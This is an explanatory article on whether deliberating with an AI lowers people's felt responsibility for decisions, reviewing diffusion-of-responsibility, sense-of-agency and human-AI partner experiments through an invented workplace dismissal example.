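# Felt shared responsibility in human-AI deliberation and its effect on decisions

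## What does it mean to share responsibility for a decision with an AI?

In human-AI deliberation, a person and an AI system together weigh reasons about a decision that the person will make. The AI system can't lose a job or pay damages if the decision turns out badly. But after a long discussion with a partner that raises objections and suggests options, the person may feel that the two of them decided together. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a similar effect between people called diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible when others could also act or decide. Whether this also happens with an AI partner, and whether it does any harm, depends partly on the kind of responsibility in question.

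Suppose a shop manager in the UK suspects an employee of falsifying timesheets. She pastes the timesheets and the employee's written defence into a chatbot, spends forty minutes arguing with it about whether the pattern could have an innocent explanation, and comes away convinced that it couldn't. The next morning she signs the dismissal letter.

The manager is invented, but the practice is common. *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (Axios, 2025) describes a Resume Builder survey of 1,342 US managers, in which 65% used AI at work and 94% of those users consulted it on decisions about the people who report to them. More than half of that group used it to assess whether someone should get a promotion or a raise, or lose their job. Axios noted that the data don't distinguish managers who organise notes for a performance review from those who ask the chatbot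 whom to lay off.

### Six notions that can come apart

"Responsibility" could refer to at least six things in the manager's case. They often change together, but each can change without the others.

| Notion | Definition | What could change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | How far a person experiences a decision and its outcome as their own to answer for | She recalls that the chatbot raised the decisive point, and the dismissal weighs on her less |
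| Accountability | The expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or sanction it | Head office announces that it will review every dismissal |
| Attributed responsibility | The share of credit or blame that observers assign to each party | Colleagues hear about the chat and blame the chatbot for part of it |
| Sense of agency | The experience of causing or controlling an event through one's own action | HR software sends the letter overnight, so she never has the experience of sending it |
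| Decision ownership | The feeling that a judgment or piece of work is one's own | She works the reasoning out again in her own words, and it starts to feel like hers |
| Legal liability | Exposure to a legal claim or penalty | Parliament changes the rules on who may claim unfair dismissal |

Legal responsibility is the easiest of these to separate from what the manager feels. To defend a misconduct dismissal in a UK employment tribunal, an employer has to show, among other things, that it genuinely believed the employee was guilty and had reasonable grounds for the belief. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, warn that a tribunal may compare the manager's prompts and the chatbot's replies with the evidence, and may doubt that she ever formed a belief of her own. They think that saying she agreed with the chatbot won't help her much, because the tribunal will look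 at what informed the decision at the time. Howard Kennedy, another law firm, says in *AI in employment procedures* that the decision-maker must have "owned" the decision for it to be defensible, though the firm knew of no tribunal that had formally considered the point. The manager could be entirely sure that the judgment was hers and still lose because the chatbot's summary left out an email that supported the employee.

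Observers can also assign responsibility with little regard for who did what. In August 2026 Luna, an AI agent running an experimental shop in San Francisco, recommended "parting ways" with a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026), Luna did so only after staff at Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, prompted it to retrieve its own attendance policy. Human staff then reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker. Yet TIME headlined its story *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), naming the Anthropic model underneath Luna, and The Next Web used *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Both headlines attribute the firing to the AI, although people carried it out. Blaming a machine for a choice that people made or set up is called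 moral outsourcing.

Agency and ownership are harder to separate. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes psychological ownership as the feeling that an outcome is "mine", and says it can come from perceived control, intimate knowledge of the work, and investing oneself in it. Because control is only one of these sources, a person can direct a piece of work without feeling that its content is theirs. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, therefore measure "decision agency", the sense of controlling how the work proceeds, separately from ownership of the result. Ownership also isn't closely tied to whether a person could have done the work alone. In the survey behind *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), only 42% of respondents said they could definitely have done their high-ownership task without AI, against 63% for their low-ownership task. They said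 ownership depended on who had led the process and made the decisions along the way.

Felt responsibility is the notion that matters most for the effects of deliberation, and it may also be the least stable. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a conceptual paper, notes that someone who consults a language model can say both "I only used a tool" and "it was my decision". The manager might say the second to her boss and the first to herself at two in the morning. (Philosophers also argue about responsibility gaps, harms for which nobody seems fairly to blame, but that dispute concerns what people ought to answer for.)

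### Deliberation, advice and delegation

Talking through a decision is one of many ways to involve an AI in it. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decision-making with language models and sorted the roles of person and model into 17 recurring patterns. A coarser division is enough for questions of responsibility.

In delegation, the AI acts. The 20% of managers in the Resume Builder survey who let AI make decisions without human input were delegating. Luna's shop came close to delegation, although people kept the final step. In one-shot advice, the AI makes a recommendation and the person accepts or rejects it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that most research on AI-assisted decisions has studied one-shot advice, and that it suits real disagreements badly because people often accept some of an adviser's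 reasons and reject others. They built an alternative system in which the person and the AI discuss the evidence while the person is weighing it. Each gives a view on the separate considerations, they argue about the ones where they differ, and either may revise.

With one-shot advice, the manager would see something like "misconduct likely, dismissal justified" and could only accept or reject it. In deliberation, she can agree that the timesheets don't add up, dispute that this proves intent, and get a reply. The distinction isn't sharp, because a chat that opens with "should I sack him?" starts as one-shot advice and becomes deliberation when she responds to the answer.

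The difference matters for responsibility because, with one-shot advice, it is easy to tell what the machine recommended from what the person did with it. After forty minutes of discussion, the manager may be unable to say which of her reasons were originally hers. That could weaken her sense that the decision is hers. But the discussion could also strengthen that sense, because by arguing she invests herself in the decision and gets to know the case, which are two of the three routes to ownership.

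### How researchers measure these things

Researchers mostly measure felt responsibility by asking people about it. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants reported illegal online content with an AI assistant's help, then rated their agreement with separate statements, including that they felt in control of their decisions, that they felt responsible for the outcomes, and that they just followed the AI's suggestions. A participant could agree with all three, and averaging the ratings would hide that.

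Researchers often measure attributed responsibility with a slider that has one party at each end. Participants in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) read about a two-member team assessing loan applications and placed responsibility for the outcome somewhere between 0 (the first employee) and 100 (the AI, or a second employee). Such a slider forces responsibility into a fixed sum, so whatever the AI gains the person must lose. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an automated system, used separate seven-point ratings for the overseer, the system and its developer, so the ratings could move by different amounts, which a single slider can't show. The number of actions open to the overseer affected the ratings of both overseer and system, but the test statistic was far larger for the overseer (H = 98.87, against 11.35).

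Ratings of responsibility may also not match how people act. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, with 50 as an equal split. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, participants assigned an average share of about 36 to AI advisers and 38 to human advisers. The punishments they chose didn't match these ratings.

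A deeper problem with self-report is that people can't report an influence they didn't notice. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), ten people rated their own and the AI's contributions to a piece of work, then rated them again after seeing an analysis of their chat logs. Nine said the analysis showed them something about the collaboration that they had missed. Ratings of how much the AI had shaped the goals changed by an average of 1.6 points on a five-point scale, but the mean fell by only 0.4 points, so some people must have raised their ratings while others lowered them. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single rating taken straight after a conversation. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out another weakness of explicit agency reports, which is that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes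 to hear.

Another problem with ownership scales is that they can include accountability. *The New Social Image* (2026) drew on the Psychological Ownership Questionnaire, which Avey and colleagues developed for workplaces. The questionnaire has subscales for territoriality, self-efficacy, belonging, identification with the organisation and accountability. If a researcher uses the total score and finds that people high in ownership also feel more accountable, the correlation may arise because the total already includes accountability.

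Temporal binding may offer a way to measure people's sense of agency without relying on self-report. When people act voluntarily and something follows, they tend to perceive the action as later and its effect as earlier than they were, so the interval seems shorter. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, used this measure alongside a rating. Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and lost more points the longer it grew. They could stop it themselves, and in some blocks "Bobby", a program they believed to be an independent partner, could stop it too. After each trial, they held down the space bar to reproduce the interval between the circle stopping and a tone, then rated their control from 1 to 100. When Bobby could also act, participants reported less control but showed stronger binding, which is usually interpreted as a greater sense of agency.

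Le and colleagues suggest that the rating measures a conscious attribution of responsibility, while binding measures how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. That may be right, but other findings suggest that binding is a poor measure of any kind of agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, found no correlation between people's scores on the two kinds of measure. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments in which binding appeared at a comparable strength without any intended action. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictably a movement produces its sensory result. In the virtual-reality experiments of Mariano and Stanco (2026), binding appeared only when the effect followed the action by 200 milliseconds and not at longer delays,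 whereas the consequences of a dismissal unfold over weeks.

That leaves behaviour, meaning whether people check the AI's claims and whether they turn to another person, such as a colleague, friend or professional, for advice or support (help-seeking). Behaviour matters most, but the same behaviour can have different causes. In an experiment with 800 people preparing for a negotiation, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues found that requests to verify or challenge the AI's analysis were uncommon. The participants may have felt that they weren't responsible for the result, trusted the AI, or run short of time in the timed exercise. Similarly, a manager who never rings HR might feel no need to share the burden, or might feel it so heavily that she is embarrassed to ask.

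### Agency over an action, an outcome and a decision

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* explains the sense of agency by separating feeling in control of an action from feeling in control of its outcome. Its example is a member of a firing squad, who knows whether he pulled the trigger but may not know whether his rifle held a blank or whether his bullet hit the prisoner. The paper does not address whether he chose to be there.

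Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that this third thing, decision-level agency, deserves its own category. It is the experience of originating a decision and committing to it. It requires no movement, since the manager would have it just as much if she had decided to keep the employee on and done nothing. In her case, signing the letter is the action, the employee's loss of the job is the outcome, and the decision happened the evening before, when she concluded that he had lied.

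According to Kong, most research on agency concerns outcomes, a moderate amount concerns actions, and work on decisions is "almost absent". Binding tasks and most control ratings concern a keypress and its effect. A chatbot influences the person earlier, by making some options salient and framing the trade-offs between them. Kong grants that a book or an expert's article can do this too, but a chatbot adapts to each reply while the person is still deciding. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of their agency over decisions and leave measures of agency over outcomes unchanged. If so, laboratory tasks with buttons and tones could miss the effect of deliberation altogether.

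This prediction has not yet been tested experimentally, and the proposed test relies largely on ratings. Someone may sincerely report that a decision was entirely their own when a chatbot had narrowed their options without their noticing. Kong distinguishes the experience of authorship from the actual capacity to govern one's own decisions, and ratings can measure only the experience.

### The hypothesis

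The worry about deliberating with AI is a chain with four links:

collaborative conversation → lower felt responsibility → less checking and less help-seeking → worse decisions

The first arrow in the chain is diffusion of responsibility, with a machine in place of the other person. For it to hold, felt responsibility has to fall before the manager signs, while she could still check something. Most questionnaires measure it after the decision, when a low rating might just be an excuse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished legal and moral responsibility from a "sense of responsibility" that involves thinking ahead about consequences. The chain depends on this forward-looking kind.

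The second arrow runs from felt responsibility to behavior. Checking less can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it misses, instead of checking. But a conversation could also reduce checking by building trust, even if felt responsibility played no part. The same article reports a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for the car, yet their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to retake control. A study would therefore have to show both that people check less after talking with an AI and that a drop in felt responsibility caused this.

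The last arrow depends on whether the AI is right. If the chatbot is right about the timesheets, the manager loses nothing by failing to check. The harm comes from overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and from poor calibration, which is a mismatch between how confident she is and how often she is right. Even when the chatbot is wrong, her decision is worse only if she or the colleague she didn't call would have caught the mistake. The discussion may also have corrected other mistakes that she would have made alone.

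## Why do people feel less responsible when they decide with others?

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on emergencies. In *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students sit in separate rooms and discuss college life over an intercom. One of the voices, which was a recording, began to stammer and asked for help with a seizure. Each student could hear this but couldn't tell what the others were doing about it. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. The figure fell to 62% when they thought one other student was listening, and to 31% when they thought four were. Psychologists call this drop in helping the bystander effect.

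Darley and Latané reasoned that a lone listener bears all the blame for doing nothing, while each of five listeners bears only a share of it and can hope that somebody else has already gone to help. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned, and many were visibly upset. When the researchers asked later, students said the presence of others had made no difference to them.

A victim isn't necessarily worse off when each person is less willing to help. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with a lone listener. This is true only if the others can help. In the experiment they were recordings, so the victim's chance of getting help was 31%.

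*Social Agency as a continuum* notes that psychologists have since used the same idea to explain social loafing, where people put less effort into group tasks, and why people take more risks in groups. A joint decision is slightly different, because everyone on a committee votes and nobody can assume that someone else has already dealt with the matter. There are two main explanations for why committee members might still feel less responsible.

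One explanation is that people want to feel less responsible. Regret is worse when the choice was your own, so deciding with others offers some protection from regret and from other people's blame. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, give the example of a doctor who documents that her colleagues confirmed a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, she can defend herself better against both regret and a malpractice claim. The other explanation is that the presence of someone else who could act weakens a person's sense of agency, whether or not she wants to feel less responsible.

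People may also feel less responsible because they have less influence. Suppose five people decide by majority and the other four vote at random. Your vote decides the outcome only if they split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time. If each of them has an 80% chance of picking the better option, this falls to about 15%. Someone who reports feeling less responsible for the result of such a vote may therefore be right that they are less responsible.

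### Joining a group after a bad result

El Zein and Bahrami tested the first explanation in two online experiments, with 125 and 496 participants. Each person played 48 rounds. At the start of each round, before seeing the options, they chose whether to play alone or in a group with four others. They were then shown two lotteries, with the chances of each one's better and worse outcomes, and picked one. In a group, everyone played the lottery that got at least three of the five votes. At the end of the round, they saw what both lotteries had paid.

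The groups were artificial because the other votes came from people who had done the task earlier. In the first experiment, those earlier votes alone determined the group's choice, although participants believed their own votes counted. In the second experiment, participants' votes did count.

People who had just done badly on their own were more likely to join the group for the next round than people who had just done well. El Zein and Bahrami scored each result by subtracting what the other lottery paid from what the participant got, so a bad result could reflect both loss and regret. For example, winning 50 when the other lottery paid 200 counted as −150.

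Participants who had done badly in a group were also more likely to switch, in their case back to playing alone, so much of the effect could be a general habit of changing something after a bad result. The better evidence that people join groups to avoid responsibility is that the size of the result affected switching only among those who had been playing alone. The worse their result, the more likely they were to join the group. Even this evidence is modest. The effect was significant in the larger experiment (p = 0.04) and when El Zein and Bahrami pooled the two (p = 0.01), but not in the smaller one (p = 0.17).

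About half of the participants hardly reacted to results. In the first experiment, 60 of 125 participants made the same choice, to decide alone or in a group, in more than 90% of rounds, as did 269 of 496 in the second. Their standing preference for company or independence seems to have outweighed recent results.

Still, other evidence suggests that choosing is a burden. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* reports two studies in which participants were less happy after making a choice themselves than after a partner had made it, regardless of the outcome.

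### Measuring regret before it happens

El Zein and Bahrami also predicted that people would worry less about future regret when they voted in a group. To test this they needed a number for regret that nobody had felt yet. Call the better outcome of lottery 1 x1 and its worse outcome y1, and likewise x2 and y2 for lottery 2. The anticipated regret (AR) of each choice is the gap between its own worst outcome and the other lottery's best:

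AR1 = |y1 − x2|

AR2 = |y2 − x1|

ΔAR = AR2 − AR1

Suppose lottery 1 pays either 200 or −50, and lottery 2 pays either 50 or −200. Someone who picks lottery 1 could get −50 and see that lottery 2 paid 50, so AR1 = |−50 − 50| = 100. Someone who picks lottery 2 could get −200 and see that lottery 1 paid 200, so AR2 = |−200 − 200| = 400. The difference, ΔAR, is 300, so choosing lottery 1 avoids more regret.

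Unlike expected value, which is the average a lottery would pay over many plays, the regret formula ignores probabilities. Say lottery 1 has a 20% chance of its better outcome and lottery 2 has an 80% chance. The expected value is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × (−50) = 0 for lottery 1 and 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−200) = 0 for lottery 2. A person who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent between them, but a person who wanted to avoid regret would still take lottery 1. In the experiments, the two measures usually pointed to the same lottery (their correlation was 0.75), so separating them depended on the statistical model.

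Both measures helped predict which lottery people chose, but less well in group rounds. In El Zein and Bahrami's explanation, regret predicted choices less well in these rounds because people who will share responsibility for a bad result expect to regret it less, and so have less reason to avoid it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because expected value also had less influence on choices made in groups. This drop appeared in both experiments, whereas the drop for regret appeared only in the larger one (p = 0.01, against p > 0.5 in the smaller). El Zein and Bahrami suggest social loafing as a further cause. People have less reason to work out which lottery is better if their vote probably won't decide the outcome. Participants also chose when to join a group, so they may have joined more often when they were tired or bored. El Zein and Bahrami inferred the role of responsibility from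 choices and didn't ask people how responsible they felt, so it's hard to tell from the data whether participants felt relieved of responsibility or made less effort.

This protection may also have helped people's next decisions. After a bad result from a choice they made alone, people followed expected value less closely in the next round than they did after a good result. This did not happen after a bad result from a group vote they had agreed with. Feeling fully responsible for a bad decision therefore seems to have made the next one slightly worse, at least over a few seconds. But El Zein and Bahrami also warn that people who are shielded from a bad result may be less inclined to re-examine the choice that led to it.

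### Losing control to someone who does nothing

Feeling less responsible may be more than an excuse people make to escape regret after things go wrong. *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) tested this by having participants take actions with more or less unpleasant results, sometimes with another person present who could have acted. Participants reported a weaker sense of agency when the other person was there, although it was always obvious who had caused the result. Their brain activity also showed a smaller response to the result, which Beyer and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were monitoring it less.

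In a follow-up experiment, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), participants watched a balloon inflate towards a pin. If they pressed a button to stop it, they lost between 1 and 30 points, with smaller losses for larger balloons. If it burst, they lost 80 to 99. In half of the rounds, a second player, actually a computer program, could stop the balloon instead, and then the participant lost nothing. These losses imitate an emergency, in which helping is inconvenient, nobody helping is worse, and someone else helping is most convenient.

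The 20 people in the brain scanner rated their control over the result about half a point lower, on an eight-point scale, when the other player could have stepped in, even though that player had done nothing. The analysis covered only the rounds in which the participant pressed the button, and a red frame around the participant's picture confirmed who had acted.

*Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* attributes diffusion partly to ambiguity, because a second actor makes it harder to tell who caused what. That account fits many real groups, but it can't explain the balloon result, where nothing was ambiguous. Blame-shifting doesn't explain it well either. Someone who wanted an excuse would presumably use it most after a heavy loss, but the other player's presence didn't have a detectably larger effect after larger losses. The experiment had so few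 participants, though, that it could have missed a small difference.

Beyer and colleagues propose that when someone else is present, people have to think about what that person will do, which makes it harder to decide when to act, and that a decision feels less like one's own when it is harder to make. The brain scans support this only in part. Two regions associated with thinking about other minds, the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction, were more active when the other player was present, but greater activity went with lower ratings of control only in the precuneus.

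The other person may not even need to be involved, as long as the participant thinks they are. Hughes and Gooding (2025), in *ERP correlates of agency processing in joint action*, had a participant and an experimenter move a pointer together, as in a Ouija board game, with a cloth hiding their hands. In some of the "joint" rounds the experimenter never touched the pointer. Participants still felt less responsible for the result than when they knew they were moving it alone. (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*, looked for a similar effect with a robot as the partner.)

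### From actions to decisions

A manager who consults a chatbot about a dismissal is making a decision, rather than performing an action like stopping a balloon. El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, tried to study decisions directly. Forty people chose between pairs of gambles while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. They chose alone, with one other player, or in a group of five, or another player chose for them. In pairs, the computer selected one of the two players' choices, and in groups, the majority decided. Participants rated their responsibility just before they saw the result in some rounds and just after in others.

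Participants felt less responsible as more people shared the decision, and this pattern was significant in 39 of the 40 people. Going from alone to a pair lowered ratings by 0.76 standard deviations, and going from a pair to a group of five lowered them by only another 0.24. Reduced influence could explain part of this, since the participant's choice prevailed in only half of the shared rounds. But it prevailed equally often in pairs and in groups, so the extra drop in groups must have another cause, perhaps what people believed about the power of their vote.

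The study also tested the blame explanation and found little support for it. El Zein and colleagues expected people in groups to claim more credit for good results and to disown bad ones. People did claim extra credit when their own choice had prevailed. But bad results lowered their responsibility ratings only when they played alone, not when they played in groups. A bad result in this study only meant missing a small bonus, so people had little blame to avoid.

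The brain's response about a fifth of a second after the result appeared was strongest when people had chosen alone and weakened as responsibility fell. Brain activity also differed before people chose. About half a second after the gambles appeared, activity associated with preparing to press a button was weaker in shared rounds than in private ones. El Zein and colleagues take this as a sign that people were less engaged in the decision itself, which would matter more for the worry about AI than a weaker response to the result. They call the effect weak, and it passed their correction for multiple comparisons only in a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. People took about as long to choose with others as alone.

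People who decide together can hold their partners heavily responsible and still feel more than half responsible themselves. Jaquiery, El Zein and colleagues (2022), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, had 500 people vote on gambles in groups of three and then rate each member's responsibility from 0 to 100. Participants gave themselves 57 on average and each of the others 64, for a total of about 185, so they weren't dividing a fixed 100 points among the group. They also felt more responsible when they received the result themselves (60, against 55 when someone else did), even though the computer chose who would receive it only after the vote.

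### When following someone else makes it worse

Woolley and Sah (2025), in *Kicking Yourself*, found that advice from another person can increase self-blame. Their participants chose between two lotteries, one of which had clearly better prizes. Some first received advice from a person who knew no more than they did and recommended the worse lottery. In four of the five studies, participants then received the lowest possible prize, 10 cents. According to Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame*, people who had received this advice felt more to blame and more in control than people who had decided alone. Woolley and Sah explain that people who go against their own judgment can easily picture the better choice they nearly made.

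This finding, from about 3,200 participants in total, seriously challenges any simple claim that sharing a decision reduces regret. But it applies to a narrow case. The effect disappeared when people rejected the bad advice and when the advice matched what they already thought. The advice was also plainly poor, whereas an AI system or a colleague usually offers reasons that could change someone's mind. The manager would probably blame herself more if she privately believed her employee and gave in to the chatbot anyway, but if forty minutes of argument had really convinced her, she would not have gone against her own judgment.

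These results are also more consistent with the other studies than they first seem. When Woolley and Sah asked people to compare the situations in advance, people expected to feel less culpable after following someone else's suggestion. They felt worse only afterwards. Someone who wrongly expects relief still has a motive to decide with others, and that expectation may lead them to take less care over the decision. The expectation therefore matters more than the later regret in explaining how conversation could lead to worse decisions.

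### What the partner has to be able to do

Some of the partners in these experiments resemble a chatbot more than others. In the bystander and balloon studies, participants believed the other person could act. That belief seems to be enough to weaken a sense of control, even if the other person does nothing. An AI agent with access to the HR system could also act, but a chatbot that can only reply to messages couldn't.

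In the lottery and gambling studies, the partner had a vote, which reduced the participant's real influence. Part of the drop in felt responsibility may accurately reflect that reduction. In the brain-recording study, felt responsibility fell even though only the participant received the winnings, so the partner didn't need a stake in the result for the drop to occur.

Blame is harder to assess. The idea that people join groups for protection depends heavily on having someone to blame, but the partners in the voting studies were anonymous strangers, and no outsider held anyone to account. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about private regret but very little about what people do when they expect a boss or a tribunal to question them.

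None of the voting studies involved a discussion. El Zein says in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Groups Decisions Less Burdensome to the Brain Than Solo Ones* (2022) that she would expect stronger effects if people really made the decision together, but her experiment couldn't test that. Of the partners studied, Woolley and Sah's adviser had the formal powers most like a chatbot's, because the adviser could neither act nor vote. Getting advice didn't make people feel less responsible for a bad result, and those who followed it against their own judgment felt more responsible.

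## Do people feel less responsible when the partner is an AI?

Whether people feel less responsible with an AI partner depends on what it is compared with. A manager who discusses a dismissal with a chatbot could instead have decided alone or asked a colleague in HR. Experiments that compare a machine partner with no partner mostly find that people feel less in control or less responsible with the machine. When the comparison is with a human partner, experiments find either no clear difference or more responsibility with the machine. Both sets of findings could be true, but few experiments have compared deciding alone, with a machine and with another person.

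### A partner that could stop the circle

In their experiments with the growing circle, Le and colleagues used a partner with almost no presence. "Bobby", a program that could also stop the circle, appeared only as a smiling emoji. Participants lost fewer points the later they stopped the circle, but they lost the most if it turned red before anyone stopped it. The game closely follows the balloon experiments of Beyer and colleagues, in which the other player was supposedly human.

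In the first experiment, 123 people rated their control over the result at 68.7 out of 100 when they played alone and 63.5 when Bobby could also act. In the second, with 102 people, ratings fell from 71.6 to 62.0. The analysis included only rounds in which the participant acted, and a message after each round confirmed who had stopped the circle. People therefore felt less control over the result even when they knew they had stopped the circle themselves.

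The second experiment also included rounds in which Bobby could only watch. In those rounds, participants rated their control at 69.7, which wasn't significantly different from their rating when playing alone (p = 0.19). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times as likely if watching had no effect as if it had one. This suggests that people felt less in control because Bobby could intervene, and that Bobby's presence alone made little difference.

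The ratings are useful only for comparison, because participants in the first experiment gave themselves an average of 32 out of 100 even for rounds in which they pressed nothing and the circle stopped by itself.

Participants also acted less often when Bobby could act. They stopped the circle in 82% of rounds alone and 68% with Bobby in the first experiment, and in 83% and 66% in the second. Much of this drop may be mechanical, although it resembles the bystander effect. Le and colleagues programmed Bobby to respond in 30% of rounds, once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size, and participants could no longer stop the circle after Bobby had. The best strategy was to wait until just before the circle turned red, so Bobby would often have acted before people who were playing well. Participation fell by only 14 and 17 percentage points, so Bobby's actions could account for the whole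 drop. The figures can't show how many people held back in the hope that Bobby would act.

### Robots, pumps and people

Playing with a physical robot also lowers people's ratings of their control. Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues, in *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, had 18 people play the balloon game opposite Cozmo, a small wheeled robot. Cozmo went into sleep mode in half of the rounds. In the others, it moved to its own cube and could stop the balloon by tapping the cube. When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.47 out of 8 with Cozmo asleep and 6.21 with Cozmo playing.

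Ciardo and colleagues found almost the same drop in a later experiment with 30 people, from 6.50 to 6.23. Participants lost slightly fewer points when Cozmo was playing, so worse results can't explain why they felt less in control. The drop is about 4% of the scale, compared with 5% and 10% in the two experiments with Bobby. In Beyer and colleagues' brain-scanning experiment, a supposedly human partner lowered ratings by about 7% of the scale.

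The researchers then replaced Cozmo with a faulty air pump that sometimes stopped inflating the balloon. Like Cozmo, the pump could save participants from losing points, but they didn't have to infer any intentions behind what it did. Participants rated their control at 5.82 with a reliable pump and 5.72 with the faulty one, a difference that wasn't significant. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that a machine reduces people's sense of control when they see it as an agent with intentions.

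This fits the idea that people feel less in control because they are trying to predict what somebody else will do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The drop was 0.27 with the robot and 0.10 with the pump, in separate groups of only 30 people, and a significant drop in one group but not the other doesn't show that the two drops differ. Le and colleagues also found no correlation (r = −0.04) between ratings of control and scores on a questionnaire about how readily people attribute human qualities to machines and other non-human things. But the questionnaire measures a general tendency, and someone who doesn't think cars have intentions might still have wondered what Bobby was about to do.

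In a third experiment, 26 people played with Cozmo in one session and with a person in another. They could see only the person's hand, so facial expressions couldn't affect the result. The human and the robot reduced participants' sense of control to a similar extent. A sample this small could miss a modest difference, but the result gives no reason to think a machine has a much weaker effect than a person.

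### Time estimates point in different directions

Temporal binding was stronger with Bobby than alone in both experiments, even though participants rated their control lower. Participants reproduced the interval between the tone and the circle changing colour. Shorter estimates mean stronger binding, which is supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency. In the first experiment, the average estimate was 98% of the interval's true length alone and 91% with Bobby. In the second, the averages were 89% and 84%.

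Le and colleagues suggest that participants had more choice when Bobby could act. Someone playing alone had to press the key to avoid the worst result, whereas someone playing with Bobby could wait and hope that it would act. Pressing the key was therefore more of a deliberate choice with Bobby, and earlier research had linked greater choice to stronger binding. With AI advice too, a person who could have let the machine decide may feel more strongly that she made the decision herself.

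The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The difference in binding was small in both experiments, and Le and colleagues describe the Bayesian support from the first as "anecdotal". In the second experiment, binding when Bobby could act (84%) did not differ significantly from binding when Bobby only watched (87%), even though watching gave participants no extra options.

Earlier experiments with computers had found less binding, or none. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) reviews a study by Obhi and Hall in which people tapped a touchpad and heard a tone. They believed that a partner behind a curtain could also cause the tone, and after each tap they were given false feedback about who had caused it. With a human partner, people showed binding even when they thought the partner had caused the tone, but with a computer they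 showed none, even when they correctly thought they had caused it themselves. Obhi and Hall suggest that two people working together automatically form a shared identity as "we", but that a person and a computer may not.

Whether people see the machine as having intentions might explain some of the disagreement. Le and colleagues introduced Bobby in a way that encouraged participants to see it as an agent with intentions. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, found binding even for actions that a humanoid robot performed, and the binding was stronger in people who attributed more intentionality to robots. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, found that people developed a sense of joint agency with a robot when the researchers presented it as an intentional agent.

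But binding may not measure the same thing with a machine as with a person. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding was related to the sense of agency in human pairs but not in human-computer pairs. The stronger binding with Bobby is therefore poor evidence that an AI partner makes people feel more responsible.

### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

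*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports an experiment in Jena, Germany, that came closer to testing responsibility for a harmful decision than the experiments on control over a balloon or a circle. It used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the recipient has to accept it. It is also the only one of these experiments to compare how responsible people feel when they decide alone, with another person and with a computer.

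The decider chose between a selfish option, which paid the decider €12 and the recipient €2, and an equal option, which paid each of them €10. In the shared versions, two deciders each made this choice, and the selfish option took effect only if both chose it. Each decider then received €12 and the recipient €2. Otherwise, all three players received €10 each.

In the computer version, a computer made the second decider's choice, but a person still held that role and received the money. The computer chose the selfish option as often as human deciders had in an earlier session. Participants knew this, so they had the same information about what to expect from the computer as from a person. Of the 399 participants, about 60 made active decisions in each version.

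Before learning the result, deciders used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible they would feel if the selfish option went ahead. People who decided alone gave ratings 14.1 points higher than people who decided with another person (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 20.5). People who decided with a computer gave ratings 2.4 points lower than those who decided with a person, not a significant difference (p = 0.48, interval −8.9 to 4.2). The gap between deciding alone and deciding with a computer was therefore about 16 points.

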